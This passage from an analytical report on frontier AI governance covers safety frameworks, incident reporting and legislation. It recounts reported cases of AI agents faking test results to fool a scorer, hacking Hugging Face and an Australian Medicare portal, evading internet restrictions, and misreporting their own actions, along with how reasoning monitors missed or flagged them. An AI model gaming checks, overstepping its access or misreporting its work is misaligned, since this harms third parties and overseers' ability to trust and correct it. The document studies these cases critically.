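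At OpenAI's request, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company studying the agents' records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours. But they had read about the test online and expected its automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so many of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

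In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reported that more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately faked. All the examples the team saw were trial runs that were easy to notice, and it found no case in which an agent had altered the original source of the transcripts. The agents mostly tried to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, they had tried to change the evidence that a human reviewer would use, and a more capable model might succeed.

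METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards had worked. The evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate its own failings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
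- In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service and the evaluations resumed, while the leaders of the response remained unaware of how much the agents had been communicating.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack.

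OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors. An alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and they had let the evaluation continue after the alert in June.

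The incident exposes a problem with capability testing, which is that evaluators have to remove some of a model's protections to find out how dangerous it is, and then depend on the test environment to contain it. As models get stronger, testing becomes more necessary, but the containment becomes harder to trust. In the weeks after the attack, two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reported.

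OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, this time in training, got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Detection had improved greatly since July. An alert arrived after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

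### The release that OpenAI called off

Eight days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission when it should have, and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done. It behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

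The model did give up less often on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. An agent has to work past some obstacles to be useful, but if it never stops, it may go around one that somebody put there on purpose. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the decline and keep working on the underlying model.

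This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a launch. The company dropped the planned launch of a model that was better at some of the work customers would pay for, because of the kind of behaviour it was only tracking in early 2025. Its promise after the GPT-4o update seems to have had some effect.

It is harder to judge how far the result generalises. OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and chose to apply it. Jain described that standard only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether a slightly better score would have been enough. The company was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into another firm two months earlier, and after the September incident it had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A developer with no incidents in the past year and a rival about to launch might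 interpret the same results differently.

Also, a company that calls off a release can still use the model internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for the public, so it would not have come up at a launch meeting.

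## Company safety policies with capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. It can apply earlier than a launch meeting, including to models that nobody plans to launch. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have the specified safeguards in place before it continues training or releases the model. The highest thresholds usually restrict development as well as release, because someone could steal a model, or the developer could lose control of it, before any customer has used it.

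The main advantage of capability thresholds over case-by-case decisions is that the company sets them before it knows how much money the model could make. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and other developers followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and how the company will update the policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

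### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally multiplied the effective scale of AI training by nine in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), which is two years of growth in one.

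The evidence goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway.

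Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define and revised it in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, progress would not count as doubled if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. In February, under an earlier version, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

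OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas, including cybersecurity. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Automated tests provide the first evidence, and experts may investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

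Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 it introduced one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process that combines early-warning tests, a broader assessment of the model and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. It's less clear who could overrule that body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the section on governance as thin and the framework as still dependent on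 internal judgement.

The companies also choose which dangers to include, so a model that alarmed one company could fall outside another's rules. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. It has none specifically for cyberattacks, although its Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws unaided.

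### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

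Reuters reported that OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of strengthened controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed a wider slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

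On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI began releasing it to a limited group of organisations two days later and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

The threshold led OpenAI to delay work, warn the public about an unreleased model, and withhold the most dangerous abilities from most customers. One reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had found the framework's Critical threshold extremely high, but *Path to Astra* appeared less than 17 months after the framework. OpenAI had at least planned for a situation that might have seemed remote when it wrote the rule.

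The weakness is that OpenAI controls when a halt ends. It writes the standard for resuming work, and its leadership decides whether the safeguards meet that standard. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet specified a Critical standard but expected to do so before any model reached that level. Astra went from warning to release in 27 days. That may have been enough time, since under the framework staff should start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, had no power to block the release if it disagreed with OpenAI's decision.

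### What happens when a rival takes the risk

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

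There is some sense in this. If attackers can already get a dangerous ability elsewhere, one company's refusal to supply it protects fewer people. The trouble comes when every company reasons the same way. Suppose five developers each run a model with an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one of the five developers withdraws its model, the total risk falls only from 4.9% to 3.9%. Each developer can truthfully say that most of the risk would remain without its model, but if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 4.9%. The requirement to stay safer than the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but still lets it lower them most of the way to a careless competitor's level.

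Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with a complete rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to build on what had worked and to increase transparency and accountability.

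The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own. The remaining part of the pledge depends on competitors. A "highly capable" model here means one that has crossed the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
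| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Nothing in the table requires a company to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to continue is greatest. Clear leads may also be rare. Leading models on Epoch AI's index have recently stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, although that index measures something broader than automated research.

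Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also believes that competition can spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and so encourages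 others to do the same. He considers even the best practice that Anthropic offers as a model "woefully inadequate".

I find the company's argument stronger as a description of competition than as a reason to drop the pledge.

A promise that takes effect only once rivals have shown restraint cannot start a pause, and if every company makes such a promise, each will wait for the others. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge under pressure, and outsiders can at least see from the new text when not to count on a delay.

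The companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Other changes have made it easier to comply with. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months. It argued that the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing. That is plausible, but a regulator could have refused the extension.

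### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026 anyway. After the August slowdown, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most advanced models in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They also complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

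On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, giving it six more weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a safety problem.

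These decisions suggest that companies can show restraint despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that the frameworks bind them. The threshold rule was directly involved in the Astra slowdown, but OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic chose its delay freely, and executives can end a voluntary pause whenever they want.

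The cost of the delays is hard to judge from outside the company. Amodei called them costly, but Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, so one rise is weak evidence of what investors would tolerate over a longer pause. It also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, and may have hoped to win some of them back.

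Anthropic is working on a policy about the speed of development as well as the safeguards for individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported the plan from the company's safety roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It has met some of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of the target date, though the company itself judged whether the system was good enough.

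### Outside scores

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and information sharing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score how well the companies' disclosures showed they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

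The scores reflect only public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. But outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to pause, get little reassurance from a promise they cannot check.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. Outside experts review evidence on subjects including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, then award letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. These grades depend on the experts' judgement and predate Anthropic's rewrite and the incidents of summer 2026.

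### From voluntary policy to legal duty

GovAI notes that company frameworks became a model for legislation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents.

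SB 53 addresses part of the problem with voluntary rules, since a company that ignores its own framework now faces legal risk. But the company still decides most of what the framework says. Anthropic could have made its February changes under the law as long as it published them with a justification. The law's threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is lower than the one in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic covers such legal definitions in separate compliance documents and keeps its own policy for the most extreme risks.

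The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about what company safety policies must cover. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, they must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

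In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Its risk tiers cover the same four dangers as the code, including harmful manipulation, although the company had dropped persuasion from its own safety framework about a year earlier. Outside rules can evidently widen the range of risks a company assesses, even when they leave most of the assessment to the company.

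On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that the suit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

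California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that the company's unsafe testing created a public nuisance. Bonta referred to 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

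OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

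California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The suit names two OpenAI organisations. If a court counted only 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the court might count them differently. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order to make the company's testing safe, which would matter far more. If the court treats public statements about safety as promises to consumers, companies will have a stronger reason to keep them, but they may also promise less.

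### Safety cases

Capability thresholds are difficult to apply when a model seems close to being dangerous but nobody has shown that it is. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use before going ahead. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the reforms that followed the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

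OpenAI's 2025 framework already lists claims that a developer could use to build such an argument. To show that an AI agent will not carry out a cyberattack on its own initiative, for example, the company might claim that:

- the agent isn't capable of completing the attack;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule the attack out;
- people and monitoring programs would detect the attack and stop it;
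- the agent has no access to the outside systems it would need.

Each claim in a safety case needs its own evidence. Before the ExploitGym tests in July, OpenAI could not have relied on the agents' inability to hack, because it was still testing whether they could. A safety case would have rested largely on isolation and monitoring, and a reviewer who asked for evidence of the monitoring would have learned that the reasoning monitors were not running.

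Combining safeguards can make a safety argument much stronger, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose isolation and monitoring each fail in 1 out of 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 out of 10,000. If half of the attacks that defeat isolation also defeat monitoring, both fail in 1 out of 200, which is 50 times as often. Developers should therefore report how often both safeguards fail together, since that number matters more than the separate failure rates.

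Industry proposals are moving towards safety arguments. Anthropic recommends that developers make strong arguments that their systems are safe, instead of following a fixed list of controls. Altman and Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each capability threshold, but according to InfoCom, they did not specify how to enforce this or what role governments would have.

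They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is attractive as a single measure for a shared rule because it doesn't depend on exam questions that will soon become too easy for models. But the result varies with the text and with how the model divides it into parts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

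Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether safety cases are good enough for all the relevant developers, because companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It also warns that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be able to manipulate it. The July agents had already faked some of their results, so a reviewer would need access to the original records as well as the developer's summary.

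## Disclosure, incident reporting and correction after release

A model that passes its tests still has faults, because testers try only a small sample of what customers will do. Developers and deployers rely on finding and correcting the rest after release. The developer publishes what it knows about the model, watches how people use it, receives reports of problems, corrects faults and warns anyone else they might affect. If the hospital's note-summarising tool starts leaving out allergies, a nurse has to notice, the hospital has to tell the supplier, and the supplier has to tell the developer. Other hospitals using the tool then need a warning. Each handover takes time, and any of these organisations can drop the matter.

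### What developers publish with a model

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model. A typical card for a frontier model gives scores for ordinary and dangerous abilities, summarises what the red team found, and explains which safeguards the company added as a result. The hospital could use it to find out whether anyone had tested the model on medical text, but it would not show how often the hospital's own tool omits an allergy.

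Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, American developers mostly published model and system cards by choice, and some cards came late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It regarded the first version as experimental, but people were already using it. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That may justify skipping the tests for catastrophic harm, but non-frontier models can also harm customers.

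The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. The third and most recent edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), for which researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Each indicator records whether a company discloses a particular thing, such as the energy it used in training. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model (34), the model itself (30) and its distribution and use (36). Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information on the other six.

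The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so most of that gain disappeared in a year. But the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. The list of companies also changed.

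Following the same companies from one year to the next removes the second problem. Wan and colleagues list six whose scores fell, by an average of 15.5 points. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, together about 70% of the combined loss, while Amazon lost only two. Some of the decline is certainly real, since AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

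A high transparency score doesn't make a model safe, since a company could earn points by fully describing poor safeguards. The gaps in disclosure matter more here than the ranking. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so someone reading a system card can't tell how much of a good result comes from the model having seen the questions before. The companies also disclosed especially little about how people use their models and what effects that use has. Without usage figures, outsiders can't tell whether a hundred complaints came from a million conversations or a billion.

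### What incident databases can count

Volunteers and researchers outside the companies collect incidents in public databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors review submitted cases by hand. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the two databases and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault.

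The study recorded four things about each incident: what the system produced (text, images, audio or video), up to two groups of people it harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the cases, then each coded the rest separately, and they discussed each disagreement until they settled it.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
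|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Use the developer had not anticipated (6) |

The rows add up to more than 499 because one incident can involve several failures. When a lawyer cites invented cases in court, for example, the model has hallucinated and the lawyer has failed to check the citations. Either a more accurate model or a more careful lawyer would have prevented the harm.

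Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Most malicious use involved deepfakes, such as a cloned voice used to trick a company into paying a fraudster, or a pornographic image made without the person's consent. These victims have no account with the developer and may not know which model the attacker used, so a feedback button inside the product does little to help them. Testing the model for accuracy would not have helped them either. Among people who did use the systems, hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm.

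Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, but the earlier team had language models classify its incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

Neither set of numbers shows how common each harm is. The databases depend on cases that became public, and the press covers some harms more than others. Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 deepfake scams and 10,000 dangerous errors in AI summaries of medical notes. If newspapers cover 5% of the scams and 0.1% of the errors, a database will contain 50 scams and 10 errors, making the scams look more common than the errors.

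Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe others. Employees and students hide their use of AI where it is forbidden. Companies have little reason to publicise problems they find during development. Harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of a skill through disuse, involve no single event to report. The coding is also uncertain, because the researchers assumed the worst case when facts were missing. For example, in an incident where a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

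The databases are therefore good evidence that a kind of harm happens and of how it happens, but poor evidence of how often. Confidential reporting could bring in cases that those involved don't want made public. Li and colleagues mention that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, is developing a confidential repository for such reports.

### Ninety-seven days in the Medicare case

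Even when the developer has complete records of an incident, months can pass before the victim hears of it. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending during a test. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

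| Interval | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency, counting from 19 June, the date in Australia when the breach happened. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

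The longest delay was between the breach and its discovery. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach during a review of its models' past activity, begun after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the breach might have gone unnoticed. The Australian government hadn't detected it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why.

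OpenAI said it spent the next interval "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since the review covered billions of test and training runs. But the company could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, which would have let Services Australia secure the portal in the meantime.

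The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware reports that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The security team saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Emailing a tips address suits an outsider who has noticed a weakness, but OpenAI's own agent had used this one to get in, so the company had good reason to telephone.

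The harm was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names and left a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The delay would have been the same if the agent had seen them, because OpenAI didn't know what it had done until the company reviewed records of the agent's activity.

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six other incidents. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation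 within 12, but it set no fixed limit for complex ones.

The Medicare breach would presumably have been a complex case, since it affected a third party. So would the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents that outsiders most need to hear about therefore have no deadline, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. OpenAI also cautions that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

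The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. One of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed dated from October 2025. A model that couldn't find the information it needed uploaded a file to a public hosting service and cited that file as its source.

### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and did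 little damage.

In November 2026 a panel of four experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours. According to CalMatters, the panel also wanted developers to report more kinds of safety incident to government, and wanted state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. It recommended extending existing whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with it on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

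If such a rule had covered the Medicare breach and the time limit had run from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. A 48-hour limit would have required one by 14 August, almost four weeks before the email. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery can even give a company a reason not to look hard for breaches, unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

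Reporting an incident to a state office also does not warn the victim. California's emergency officials would have had to tell Canberra, or the law would have had to require OpenAI to notify the portal's owner directly.

A reasonable objection to the shorter limit is that after two days a company may not know what happened, and the staff writing the report may be the ones who should be containing the damage. Requiring two reports would largely solve this. The company would send a few lines within 48 hours, naming the affected systems and any urgent precautions, and a full account after investigating.

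### A public record of errors

Legal reporting covers a few serious events, but most faults in generative AI are smaller and recur. For these, the ACM's 2023 statement proposed a principle of "correctability", under which providers should maintain public repositories where people can record a system's errors and, optionally, add corrections.

Suppose a pharmacist finds that the hospital's tool has turned "no known allergy to penicillin" into "allergy to penicillin". A repository that led to a correction would need to work roughly like this:

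1. The pharmacist submits the original text, the faulty summary, the date and the version of the tool, after removing the patient's details.
2. The provider runs the same text many times, because the model may give a different answer each time.
3. An editor combines duplicate reports and publishes the entry, with a rating of how serious the error is.
4. The provider changes the model's instructions, adds a filter or retrains the model, then tests the new version on this error and on earlier ones.
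5. The provider records the result and notifies every hospital that uses the affected version.

The second step is difficult because a provider can fail to reproduce a real fault, just as tests before release can miss one. An error that occurs 2% of the time has only a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts, and the provider would need 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. A provider that stops after a handful of attempts will dismiss many genuine reports as user mistakes.

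Software companies have handled security flaws in a similar way for decades. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the company has an agreed period, often 90 days, to repair it. The finder then publishes the details, and the flaw gets a public identifier so that everyone who runs the software can check whether they have the repaired version. The delay gives the company time to act before attackers learn of the flaw.

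That procedure would suit a new jailbreak but not the pharmacist's error. Doctors would benefit from hearing about a misread allergy at once, and the information would be of no use to attackers. So the ACM's public repository makes sense for ordinary errors, with a private channel for flaws that people could exploit.

Repairs also differ, because a programmer can often find and replace a faulty line of code, but there is no such line to replace when a language model misreads an allergy. Retraining may only make the error rarer, or cause a new one elsewhere. An entry marked "fixed" would have to mean something like "down from 2% of attempts to 0.1%", and the provider would have to keep checking after each update.

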